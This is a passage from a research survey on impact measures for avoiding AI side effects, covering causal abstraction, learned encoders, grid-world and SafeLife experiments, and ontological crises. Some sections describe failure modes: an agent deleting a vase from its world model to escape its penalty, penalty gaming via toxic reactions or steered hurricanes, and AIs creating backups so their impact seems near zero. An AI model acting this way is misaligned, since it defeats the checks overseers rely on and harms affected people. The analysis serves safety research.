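Xia and Bareinboim consider the condition too strict for much practical work. Researchers rarely know the true detailed model, so they usually assume the condition without being able to check it. Compressing images or other data for machine learning violates the condition whenever the lost information affects the outcome at all.

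Their solution, *projected abstraction*, treats an intervention on a coarse variable as a random choice among the detailed interventions it could stand for. The probabilities reflect how often each one normally occurs, given its causes. In their example, an insurer offers two cheap plans, one with a 0.9 chance that a claim is approved and the other with a 0.1 chance. One company sells the better plan to four in five of its cheap-plan customers, so putting a customer on "a cheap plan" gives a 0.74 chance of approval (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Another company sells the better plan to one in five, so the chance there is 0.26.

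In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. Once the two cheap plans are merged, knowing that a customer has a cheap plan no longer determines the chance of approval, so the coarse model needs a direct causal arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim tested the effect of adding such an arrow, using images of coloured digits and a coarse variable that recorded only whether the colour was light or dark. The model with the arrow became more accurate with more data, while the model without it never learned the right answer.

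Averaging works well for predicting what usually happens, but it is risky in a penalty. Suppose that when people's cholesterol rises by 10, the increase is all LDL in 60% of cases, which raises risk by 20, and all HDL in the other 40%, which lowers risk by 10. A projected abstraction then gives the average effect on risk as 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−10) = 8. A robot cook that deliberately uses ingredients that raise only LDL isn't choosing at random from ordinary diets. It increases risk by 20, but a penalty based on the coarse model counts only 8. If the harmful option also earns more task reward, the averaging makes that option look better than it is.

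To avoid this, the penalty has to use the robot's actual choice of ingredients, so the model has to keep LDL and HDL separate. The relaxed condition is more useful for choices that people or natural processes make in their usual way than for choices the agent can make itself.

### When the map can be anything

Causal abstraction also needs a limit on how complicated the map τ may be. One strict limit is to compute each coarse variable from a separate set of detailed variables. This excludes the contrived pair "door" and "match" if the detailed variables are the vase and the door, but as with grue, what the limit excludes depends on the description one starts with.

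In neural networks, even this limit is too strict, because a network may spread one piece of information over many neurons. To test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, to the network's internal activity. They replace part of the result with the values that a different input produces, apply the inverse function and let the network finish its computation. If the output changes as it would under the algorithm, they count this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

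Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this evidence is worthless if the alignment map can be any reversible function, because for any algorithm and any network, some such map makes the algorithm pass as an abstraction of the network. The proof relies on five assumptions. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are, and the network already gives the right answers for the task. Each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can produce any output. The network also has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

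The proof works because the activity in each layer identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then convert that activity into whatever values the algorithm requires, somewhat like a lookup table, so the map performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues found that computers can learn such maps in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick one. With a complex map, untrained models with random weights passed 100% of the intervention tests. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

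In another task, a small network had to detect whether two pairs of inputs were of the same type, either both with equal members or both with unequal members. With the most complex map, even an untrained version of the network scored over 80% for one algorithm. But an algorithm that copied the first input stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the maps were not powerful enough to use the information the network contained, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers will find the map it describes.

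The proof also requires complete information about the network. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning a general rule. A map they trained did poorly on sentences with names that were not in its training data, so testing on new cases can catch some false matches.

The same caution applies to a map that assigns "vase intact" or "vase broken" to detailed states. If designers search through arbitrary maps until one passes a fixed set of intervention tests, the map they find may be only a lookup table for those tests. An impact measure built on it could fail the first time the robot does something new, which is when the measure is most needed. Designers need to restrict which maps they search, for example to linear functions, and test the chosen map on unfamiliar situations.

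Restricting which maps are allowed means assuming something about how the detailed system stores information. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and they recommend deciding case by case. Some preference among descriptions has to come from outside the formal test, as with the ugly duckling theorem.

### Well-defined variables that nobody cares about

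One can test a single coarse variable by using it as the only reward and applying bisimulation. The variable passes if bisimulation merges all states with the same value, which means that the variable's present value is enough to predict its future values under any action. The table below shows the results for some candidates from earlier examples, assuming in the third row that no glass enters or leaves the room.

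| Coarse variable | Does it pass? |
|---|---|
| The complete micro-state | Yes |
| A variable that never changes | Yes |
| The total mass of glass in the room | Yes |
| One speck of dust is undisturbed | Yes |
| The vase is intact, with no draught | Yes |
| The vase is intact, with a draught | No, because the door matters |
| Vase and door "match" | No, because the vase and door matter |

The test does exclude some bad variables without using any information about what people value. When there is a match and the robot tries to break the vase, the match disappears if the vase was intact but not if it was already broken, so "match" by itself can't be a complete coarse description. Total cholesterol fails for a similar reason in a model that includes heart disease.

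But the complete micro-state also passes the test, because it merges no two different states, and a constant passes because it merges all of them. The mass of glass passes even though it is useless for protecting a vase. In a room without a draught, a speck of dust passes as easily as the vase does.

Variables that people care about may do worse on this test than variables they don't. Whether a vase survives depends on the door, the shelf, the cat and anyone who walks past, so in most rooms "the vase is intact" would fail if tested by itself. A variable that hardly interacts with anything passes easily, so choosing variables by how well they pass would favour isolated and unchanging ones.

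The tests are most useful after the designer has decided to protect the vase. They can show that the model must also include the door, that it can leave out the dust, and that a penalty computed on the smaller model will match the penalty computed on the full one. If the designer had decided to protect a speck of dust instead, the same tests would have helped them build an equally good model that included the speck and left out the vase.

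## Taking the variables from a trained model

Bisimulation and causal abstraction can test a coarse variable only after it has been proposed. A trained system might supply one, because an agent that acts in a complicated world has already learned to summarise what its sensors record. Designers could compute the impact penalty over those summaries.

A commenter on Turner's *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* proposed something similar. Turner had said that jumbling unreachable stars is an enormous change that matters to nobody. The commenter asked how anyone would know it was enormous, since comparing two full descriptions of the universe would take an infinitely powerful computer. The commenter argued that real agents use an internal representation of the world, and that a useful agent's representation gives no weight to the air it displaces, because the air doesn't affect how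 well the agent does. If people matter so much to the agent's goals that it may need to kill them, its representation must give them a lot of weight. The commenter concluded that the representation provides a useful impact measure "for free".

### What the agent needs for its task

The argument seems right about air. Suppose the box-moving robot learns the coarsest representation that still predicts its task reward, which is the grouping given by bisimulation. States that differ only in the arrangement of the air lead to the same rewards, so this representation groups them together.

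But the same is true of two states that differ only in whether the vase is intact, as long as neither the vase nor its pieces slow the robot down. A penalty over this representation is therefore zero for breaking the vase. The direct route is still worth 0.95 and the detour 0.93, so the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

Most trained systems learn more than this minimum. A robot that has to predict everything its camera will show next would probably represent the vase. It would also represent dust, shadows and footprints, which nobody minds changing, so the designer would again have to say which variables count.

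The commenter's point about people is stronger, because an agent can't deliberately remove people from its path without some way of detecting them. But it might represent them only as obstacles. If the variable is "the corridor is blocked", it changes in the same way whether a person steps aside or the robot pushes them down the stairs. A robot can also poison someone by accident without representing people at all.

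Lindner and colleagues give an example of a reasonable-looking variable that doesn't measure the harm. An AI system runs a chemical plant, and its penalty depends on the mass of waste the plant releases. Some reactions release harmless waste such as oxygen, while others release toxic waste. The system has a reason to choose a reaction that produces a lot of product and little waste, even if most of that waste is toxic. Changing the penalty weight doesn't help, because a large weight shuts the plant down and a small one still allows the toxic reaction. A model trained to maximise production might well represent the total mass of waste, which affects pumps and storage, but not how the waste affects people.

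Krakovna discussed a smaller case on AXRP, which she credited to Armstrong. An agent passing a swimming pool may knock a bucket of water into it. People probably don't care if the water is ordinary, but they might if it is some special kind. An agent that only has to get past the pool doesn't need to tell the two apart. Krakovna suggested that designers could build human preferences into the representation over which they define the measure, into the weights on different options, or into both. On this view, a trained representation can still save a lot of work, but people have to influence what it contains.

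### Two test cases about the weather

In February 2019, Daniel Filan published *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of situations for checking such proposals (CHAI, *Daniel Filan Publishes Blog Post on Impact Measures*, 2019). He wanted to keep the discussion on how an agent should behave, because he found it tempting to judge measures by how beautiful and natural their principles seemed. Two of his fourteen cases are explicitly about the choice of variables.

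In "Chaotic Weather", an AI system has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally or cause an ice age, which cools it more efficiently. Normal cooling and the ice age change the positions and velocities of air molecules by the same amount. Filan wants the system to choose normal cooling, so the measure has to distinguish between them. He suggests using averages over regions instead of individual molecules, or the features that people use, if designers can obtain them.

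The agent's own representation would probably work here. A system that predicts the cost of cooling a building needs to represent the outside temperature, and an ice age changes that temperature far more than an air conditioner does.

In "Chaotic Hurricanes", normal cooling shifts hurricanes around at random, and they strike uninhabited land of little economic value. The system could instead send hurricanes to industrial countries, which would then emit less greenhouse gas, making the data centre easier to cool. The total number of hurricanes hardly changes, so a measure of the total alone would not detect the attack.

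A system that planned this attack would have to represent those countries' emissions. A penalty on changes to its own variables would therefore be large, as the commenter expected. But the penalty would be just as large if the system designed a cheaper solar panel that cut emissions by the same amount, and it would be almost zero if hurricanes devastated a poor country with low emissions. The system represents the countries as sources of emissions, so harm to their people affects the penalty only if it changes those emissions.

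Comparing forecasts would help distinguish hurricanes an agent causes on purpose from those it causes by accident. But in 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete impact penalty that used probabilities this way.

In a third case, from Armstrong and Levinstein, a cook's breakfast swings an election. In *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, Filan was less sure than they were that the cook's impact should count as low. A trained model could easily represent who wins the election, but that wouldn't settle whether the penalty should count it.

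### Penalties in small grid worlds

People can easily be wrong about what a penalty will make an agent do. Filan told Krakovna on AXRP that he had reread his test cases before the interview and found he had misjudged how relative reachability handles one of them. Both thought running code was more reliable than reasoning alone.

In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues trained an agent that learned a separate value for each action in each state of a small grid. Training ran for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration decreasing over the first 9,000. They combined three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability, a simpler measure based only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 was the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one.

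In one world, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer path pushes it sideways, and the agent can move it again. The agent scored 0 both without a penalty and with unreachability, whatever the baseline. Even after a sideways push, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state, so both paths get the maximum penalty. With relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent scored close to 1, because pushing the box into the corner rules out many more future states than pushing it sideways.

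The other two worlds were the sushi restaurant and the vase on a conveyor belt, which mainly test baselines. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility made the agent take the sushi off the belt every time and score 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the stepwise inaction baseline, both measures did well in all three worlds.

These scores are somewhat inflated. For each penalty and world, the experimenters tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't observe. The results show that a good weight existed in each world, but a designer who didn't already know the right behaviour would have had to find that weight another way.

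Turner and colleagues used five grid worlds in 2019. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. They usually used 30 auxiliary rewards at a time, each of which assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. The table shows which agents behaved as well as possible.

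| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
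| Same, without a model of the world | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The last agent learned entirely from experience, so it couldn't look ahead to the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

Attainable utility beat relative reachability here, but the comparison doesn't show that random rewards are a better source of value than states. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and attainable utility agents with either of those settings also failed a world. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds if it used their baseline and also counted gains.

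In both sets of experiments, the states were already short lists of objects, with no air or dust for a random reward to depend on. The experiments therefore tested baselines and deviation measures much more than ways to find an abstraction map.

### An encoder in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) took the auxiliary reward from a trained network. They used SafeLife, a set of game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a large grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid, sees a window of 25 × 25 cells, and can create or destroy a cell next to it. The eight cells around the agent stay as they are unless the agent changes them, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it.

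The agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells in marked places or for removing red cells. The game's green cells had no effect on the reward. The side-effect score used the earth mover's distance, which also appears in the metrics for merging states, to compare the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

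These worlds have billions of states, so an agent can't learn from a separate random reward for each one. Turner and colleagues instead generated a reward in three steps:

1. The agent took random actions for 100,000 steps and stored what it saw.
2. A network called a *variational autoencoder* learned to compress each stored image into one number and to reconstruct the image from it. The part that does the compressing is the *encoder*.
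3. The encoder's output became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain after each action.

The agent then trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing how much of the auxiliary reward it could attain. The penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during this training.

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with two unpenalised agents, each using a different standard learning algorithm. They also tested an agent whose auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a reduced image, and one that was penalised for every cell that differed from its initial value. The table compares the encoder's agent with the unpenalised agent that used the same learning algorithm, and the encoder's penalty with the penalty for changed cells.

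| Task | Side effects with encoder | Reward with encoder | Penalty for every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% of unpenalised | Higher | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of unpenalised | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |

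The encoder did badly in two of these tasks. When the agent had to remove red cells, the penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects. In the task with more green cells, the penalty prevented more than a third, but the agent also earned less reward and took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for the unpenalised agent. The best result came from the task on which Turner and colleagues had tuned the settings they then used for all the others. They also evaluated the agents in the same worlds they had trained them in.

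Counting every changed cell resembles counting atoms because it treats all changes alike. It worked well against side effects in the three tasks where little changed without the agent. It failed when yellow cells kept appearing, since it penalized the agent for those too. Part of this failure comes from the baseline, because the penalty compared the grid with its starting state. The result doesn't show how the same count would perform if the baseline were a world in which the agent did nothing.

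### What the encoder contributed

The penalty's form explains some of its success. Turner and colleagues proved a bound on how much a reversible change can cost. If the agent can get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way, then for any reward between 0 and 1 per step, the attainable values of the two states differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With their discount factor of 0.97, moving a crate that the agent can put back in three steps changes the value of any auxiliary reward by at most 2.9, out of a possible 33.3. The penalty for such a move is therefore small whatever the encoder has learned, but the encoder does determine which irreversible changes the penalty detects.

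The random sum of pixels hardly reduced side effects in three of the tasks. In the task with random yellow cells, it prevented 48% of the side effects, compared with 61% for the encoder. So what the encoder learned seems to have helped, but less consistently than one would expect if it had found the right variables.

Side effects mostly increased when Turner and colleagues let the encoder use 4, 16 or 64 numbers instead of one, perhaps because the agent found the resulting rewards harder to learn. Results also got worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards, which surprised them because more rewards had helped in the grid worlds. They suspected that one reward was enough because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve. The agent stopped moving at penalty weights well above 0.5.

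A network trained to reconstruct images won't necessarily keep the information that matters to people. Suppose a camera in the room takes black-and-white pictures, with each pixel 0 or 1. The curtains cover 3,000 pixels and are open half the time. The vase covers 50 pixels and is broken in 1% of the pictures. If the encoder leaves out the curtains, the lowest possible average squared error is 3,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 750 per picture. If it leaves out the vase, the error is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.5. An encoder that outputs only one number will therefore probably record whether the curtains are open.

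The auxiliary reward then depends on how bright the curtains look. Breaking the vase doesn't affect whether the robot can open or close the curtains, so the penalty is zero. The SafeLife experiments had a similar risk. The experimenters converted the images to brightness before training the encoder, but the side-effect score depended on which cells were green.

The experiment also differs from what the commenter on Turner's essay had in mind, which was the representation an agent learns because it is useful for its goals. In SafeLife, the encoder learned from random exploration, before the agent began its task, and the penalty never used what the agent's own network had learned. The results support using a learned variable for the penalty, but the experiment didn't test whether a capable agent's own variables would include what people care about.

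### Would another model learn the same variables?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, it should matter little which trained model supplies the variables. SafeLife offers only indirect evidence on this. Turner and colleagues trained encoders on several randomly generated sets of worlds, and the penalty's performance in their data seemed to depend on the set. This could be because the encoders learned different variables or because the worlds differed in difficulty.

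A better test would train several networks on different data and check whether each network's variables can be translated into the others'. The translation would have to be simple, because Sutter and colleagues' result about alignment maps suggests that a complicated enough one could make almost any two networks appear to agree. The test should also include rare events such as a broken vase, because two networks could agree about the curtains and both leave out the vase.

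Agreement among networks would still not show that they agree with people. Ten robots trained to clean floors may all classify a small vase as an obstacle, and ten models of the same chemical plant may all track the mass of its waste.

### A classifier trained on human ratings

In 2023, Naiff and Goel proposed letting a model learn a rough concept of impact from human ratings, the way developers already use human feedback to adjust language models. They thought that existing measures such as attainable utility confuse impact with usefulness, and that years of argument over definitions had held the field back.

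They would do this only after the model had learned how its actions affect the world, so that it could connect an action, its outcome and the rating people gave. They suggest training a separate impact classifier for this, so that learning about impact doesn't alter the model's knowledge of the world.

As a sketch of how this might work, let h(s) be the trained model's internal description of state s, and let C be a classifier that predicts how people would rate the difference between two such descriptions. The agent receives

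r − μ · C(h(actual state), h(baseline state))

Suppose people rate a broken vase with some footprints as 7 out of 10, and footprints alone as 1. With μ = 0.01, the direct route is worth 0.95 − 0.07 = 0.88 and the detour is worth 0.93 − 0.01 = 0.92, so the robot takes the detour. The measure built on natural latents gave both routes nearly the same score because of the footprints. This approach takes its variables from the trained model and relies on people to indicate which ones matter.

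The classifier can't make up for a variable that the model lacks. If h is the same for a whole vase and a broken one, C gives them the same score, however many ratings it learns from. The ratings also reflect only what the raters notice. If they compare photographs of a house before and after a robot tidies it, they won't see that one wedding ring has replaced another, or that the air contains carbon monoxide.

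Naiff and Goel present no experiments, and they worry that the model may learn to manipulate the check and exploit its mistakes. They compare the proposal to training ChatGPT to decline certain requests, since declining is roughly its way of doing nothing. Users found many ways around that training. Naiff and Goel think training a model to avoid high impact in general might be harder to get around than training it on one kind of request at a time, but they say studies would have to establish this.

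Even an imperfect separate classifier has some advantages. Designers could use it to rule out high-impact actions with doubtful benefits, such as Naiff and Goel's example of restraining someone who, according to the model, might commit a crime. Krakovna suggested on AXRP that an explicit impact term, even one learned from human preferences, might make the whole reward function easier to interpret. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact score could trigger a request for feedback instead of lowering the agent's reward. The agent would then have less to gain from an action that the classifier scored slightly too low, but it could still act without asking if the score was low enough.

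### Files, accounts and records

A software agent's impact is easier to measure than a robot's, because much of the software agent's world is already divided into named things. An operating system defines files and folders, and a company's database defines accounts and records. A tester can copy these before the agent starts and, after it finishes, list what was created, changed or deleted. To separate the agent's changes from other people's, the tester also needs a second copy that runs without the agent.

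Names provide variables but don't show how important each one is. Suppose someone asks an agent to free some disk space, and it can delete either 400 temporary files, which the computer will recreate when it needs them, or the only copies of three large wedding videos. Deleting the temporary files is more than 100 times as large a change if the measure is the number of files affected. Relative reachability would do better, because the agent can restore the temporary files but not the videos. But it would penalise deleting three old error logs as much as deleting the videos, because nobody can recreate the logs either.

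A language model could probably guess from the files' names and contents that the videos matter more than the logs, so it is a natural candidate for the classifier that Naiff and Goel describe, with files in place of vases. The grid-world and SafeLife experiments don't show how good its guesses would be, because they didn't use a language model. The favour-granting experiment in *The Helpful Agent Problem* doesn't show this either, because the experimenters specified the harms beforehand.

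A useful test would include some items whose importance is hard to see, such as an empty file whose presence stops another program from deleting a backup. An agent that deleted this file while tidying up would barely change the total size or number of files, and a model that judged the deletion by the file's contents would probably classify it as harmless.

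## When the agent's model of the world changes

If the agent later learned what the empty file does, it would correctly raise its estimate of the impact of deleting it. An agent that keeps learning revises its model of the world many times, and many of these revisions improve an impact measure in the same way. But a revision can also remove or redefine the variables that the measure refers to. A penalty that passed every test under the old model may then have no effect, or protect something else.

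### A penalty that stops working as the agent learns

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a measure that counts the variables an action causally affects. While the agent's causal model is small, most actions affect only a few variables, so the count distinguishes between actions. The measure fails later, when the model is larger.

Suppose the box-moving robot's model has 20 variables, and the robot is penalized 0.05 for each one that differs from its value in a world where nobody switched the robot on. At first, its model predicts that the direct route would affect the robot's position, the box and the vase, while the detour would affect only its position and the box. After the penalty, the direct route is worth 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 and the detour 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83, so the robot takes the detour.

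Then the robot learns that its mass pulls slightly on everything in the room, and that its circuits move electrons even when it decides to stay still. In its new model, every option affects all 20 variables and gets a penalty of 1. The direct route scores −0.05, the detour −0.07 and staying still −1, so the robot goes through the vase.

The measure has saturated, as a count of atoms does, but only after passing its tests. Yudkowsky warned that this might happen when the AI was already too intelligent for anyone to shut down. He also mentioned the opposite failure, in which a measure that adds up the movements of atoms would return zero for every action once the AI concluded that there are no atoms, only quarks.

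### Ontological crises

An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent replaces the ontology in which its designers defined its goal, and the goal has no clear meaning in the new one. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent starts with classical physics, which defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms, and it then has to work out what its goal means before it can plan. An impact penalty is part of the agent's goal, so it can lose its clear meaning in the same way.

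De Blanc proposed translating the goal with a map φ from new states to old ones. If U is the utility function over the old states, the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). When φ gives probabilities for several old states, the agent averages their utilities.

To find φ, his program looks for two maps, one in each direction, that let each ontology simulate the other as accurately as possible. It translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with what the new ontology predicts directly. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares what the agent's sensors would show. It measures the errors as Kullback–Leibler divergences and tries to minimize their sum. Like bisimulation, this compares how states behave and ignores their names.

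He tried the method on an agent in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It matched the middle square to the old second or third with roughly equal probability. Only the right end has a utility of 1 in the new corridor, so the agent's goal is still to stand there.

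An impact measure would work less well under the same map. Suppose the agent also receives a penalty of 1 for each square between its starting and final positions. After translation, a step from the left end to the second square still adds 1 to the penalty, but a step from the second square to the middle adds only about 0.5. The map kept the one square specified in the goal and blurred some of the others. An impact measure is supposed to protect everything not specified in the goal, so the blurring matters more for the penalty than for the goal.

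De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite list of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and requires too much computation for large models. The search also got stuck at different answers depending on where it started, so two copies of an agent could translate the same penalty differently.

### One vase and two rules

Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for the more general case in which a concept that was clear in one imperfect model becomes ambiguous in a better one. He describes a model by its features, the environments it covers, and the probabilities that connect the features. A better model usually has more features, so several of its environments may correspond to a single old one. Let q be the function that takes each new environment to its old counterpart. A reward function R for the old model then extends to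 a function R* for the new one if

R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every new environment e that has an old counterpart

This equation doesn't cover new environments that have no old counterpart. The reward function splinters if several natural ways of extending it to those environments assign them different rewards. Some new details don't cause splintering. For example, a robot that learns which elements glass contains can go on protecting vases as before.

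In the room, suppose the designers define impact as the number of solid objects the robot destroys. The robot later adopts a model that contains only particles and the bonds between them. Read literally, the measure finds no solid objects in this model, so every action scores zero. The robot needs a rule for finding the vase among the particles. Two rules seem reasonable:

- **Form rule:** the vase is intact if its particles now make up one piece of glass in the shape of the vase.
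- **History rule:** the vase is intact if its particles have made up such a piece without interruption since the robot started.

| What happens to the vase | Form rule | History rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Intact | Intact |
| The robot carries it to another table | Intact | Intact |
| The robot smashes it | Broken | Broken |
| The robot smashes it and glues the pieces together | Broken | Broken |
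| The robot grinds it to powder and re-forms it exactly | Intact | Broken |

The rules give the same penalties in ordinary rooms, so training there cannot show which one the designers meant. They differ once the robot has a machine that can turn powder back into a vase. Suppose using the machine takes one extra step, so that going straight through the vase and then re-forming it is worth 0.94 before any penalty. The form rule does not penalize this plan, so the robot prefers it to the detour, which is worth 0.93. The history rule subtracts the 0.1 penalty for a broken vase, which reduces the plan's value to 0.84, so the robot takes the detour.

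The choice of rule also affects measures of what an agent can still achieve. Breaking the vase scored 0.5 under relative reachability because the robot couldn't restore it. Once the robot has the machine, the score falls to 0 under the form rule and stays at 0.5 under the history rule. Armstrong argues that attainable utility has a similar weakness. Preserving it limits an agent's power and side effects in typical situations, but may do neither in unusual ones.

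People would want different rules for different things. If a robot deletes a file and restores it from a backup, nobody minds the interruption, so the form rule is right. Few people would accept the form rule for a person. For a vase, the right rule may depend on whether it came from a supermarket or the owner's grandmother.

Kaj Sotala, who has written about how AI systems might learn human values, gives a legal example of the same problem. American law traditionally held that a landowner also controlled everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards", which stopped neighbours from building out over it. Control up to a limited height would have stopped them too, and the difference hardly mattered until people could fly. After the invention of the aeroplane, only the unlimited rule would let landowners forbid flights. The law sensibly adopted a limited height, but that choice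 depended on what landowners would lose and what travellers would gain, which cases about overhanging buildings couldn't settle. Sotala argues that a utility function records the preferences people already have but doesn't specify how to extend them when the world changes.

### Variables that exist only in people's models

The robot could try to choose between the rules by finding out what the owner means by "my vase". Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why this would be difficult even if the owner reasoned perfectly and had consistent preferences.

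The owner sees colours and shapes, and infers from them that there is a vase. She cares about the vase and not the colours, since she wants it to be intact even when she isn't looking. She has never known the full arrangement of its particles, and doesn't care about that either. Her values depend on a latent variable in her model of the world. To protect what she cares about, the AI has to find out which function of the variables in its own model, if any, corresponds to that variable.

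Some of the variables people care about, such as the happiness of ghosts, correspond to nothing real. Others clearly correspond to something, and *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of trees. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that the pattern recurs in many places, and that examining one tree helps predict what others are like.

The AI's predictions may therefore be wrong if it uses a person's model of the world, but if it uses its own model, the variables that the person cares about may be undefined.

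Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but people notice it only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI concludes that people want to keep mass killings out of the news.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. But people would have to predict the consequences themselves, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Observing people's behaviour isn't enough either. People can care about the happiness of someone they will never meet, but if none of their choices affects that person, their choices can't show how much they care.

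A low-impact AI doesn't always have to work out what people's values mean in its own model of the world. Suppose a family believes that ghosts live in an old house and wants them to be happy. An AI maximising the family's values would have to decide what would please the ghosts, while a low-impact AI could leave the house alone. This works only if the AI's model still contains something that corresponds to "the house", and if the AI's task doesn't require changing the house.

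### Lowering the score by changing the model

In the cases so far, the agent revised its model to make it more accurate. But the agent computes its penalty from that model, so it could lower the penalty by making the model less accurate. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein's AI estimates its impact R from its own probabilities. Naiff and Goel point out that this approach assumes the AI doesn't cheat by tampering with its model of the world.

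They compare this to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its reward. They think the incentive to tamper with a world model is even stronger, because doing so can help the agent achieve its goals in the real world, while tampering with the reward only produces a better signal. A robot that wants the box delivered gains nothing from setting its reward to the maximum and leaving the box where it is. But if it deletes the vase from its model, the penalty disappears and it can deliver the box by the direct route, which is worth 0.95 to it instead of 0.93.

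A false model usually makes an agent worse at its job, which limits this incentive. But deleting the vase from its model doesn't make the robot any worse at moving boxes. An agent loses the least performance by falsifying variables that don't affect its task, and an impact measure is supposed to protect these variables.

Whether the agent acts on the incentive depends on how it evaluates the plan. If it uses its present model to predict what will happen after the deletion, it predicts a broken vase, so the plan receives the full penalty of 0.1 and is worth 0.85, less than the detour. If it uses the penalty that its altered model will calculate, the plan is worth 0.95. An agent that learns by trial and error from those calculated penalties could therefore come to prefer the deletion.

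The model can also become distorted without the agent planning anything. Suppose designers train a single network to predict the probability p that an action breaks the vase, and also to keep its penalty low. If the true probability is 0.9 and the penalty weight is μ, training minimises

(p − 0.9)² + μp

The minimum is at p = 0.9 − μ/2. With μ = 0.1, the network predicts 0.85, which is nearly right. With μ = 1, it predicts 0.4, and with μ = 1.8 or more, it predicts that the vase is safe. A designer who raises the weight μ to make the agent more careful therefore makes its predictions less accurate.

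An agent that can modify itself might also drop the penalty, or build a successor without one. Yudkowsky saw no obvious problem here as long as the penalty is part of the agent's utility function. Such an agent would judge either plan by its current utility function, which penalizes any damage the successor does.

He did see a problem with backups, which he credited to Armstrong. Suppose two AIs have the same task, and each will take over if the other does nothing. Each correctly predicts that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so each counts its impact as close to zero, though their joint impact may be very large. A single AI might create the same situation by first building its own backup. Its model would remain accurate throughout, because it would have changed the baseline world rather than the model.

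### Possible remedies

In 2023, Naiff and Goel knew of little work on how revising or tampering with a world model affects impact measures, though they considered both problems as important as the choice of baseline. They suggested testing measures in toy worlds where the agent has to learn an imperfect model from its observations. Several remedies are possible, but each covers only part of the problem.

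Naiff and Goel would use a separate impact classifier, so that learning from human ratings doesn't change the world model. In the example above, p would then stay at 0.9 whatever the penalty weight, because the penalty would no longer affect the prediction.

This protects the model only while people are teaching the agent about impact. If the agent keeps learning afterwards, its internal description of the room changes, and the classifier may misinterpret the new description. The designers could compute the penalty with a frozen copy of the old model, but that copy would lack whatever the agent learns later. If the agent learns that a new cleaning fluid dissolves glass overnight, the frozen copy still predicts that the vase will be fine, so the agent can use the fluid without penalty.

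**Variables that translate between models.** Natural latents are guaranteed to translate only between models that make the same predictions, but agents usually replace a model because the new one predicts something different. Natural latents could still help with the vase as long as the old and new models make the same predictions about vases. But they don't determine which rule to use when the new model predicts that powder can become a vase again.

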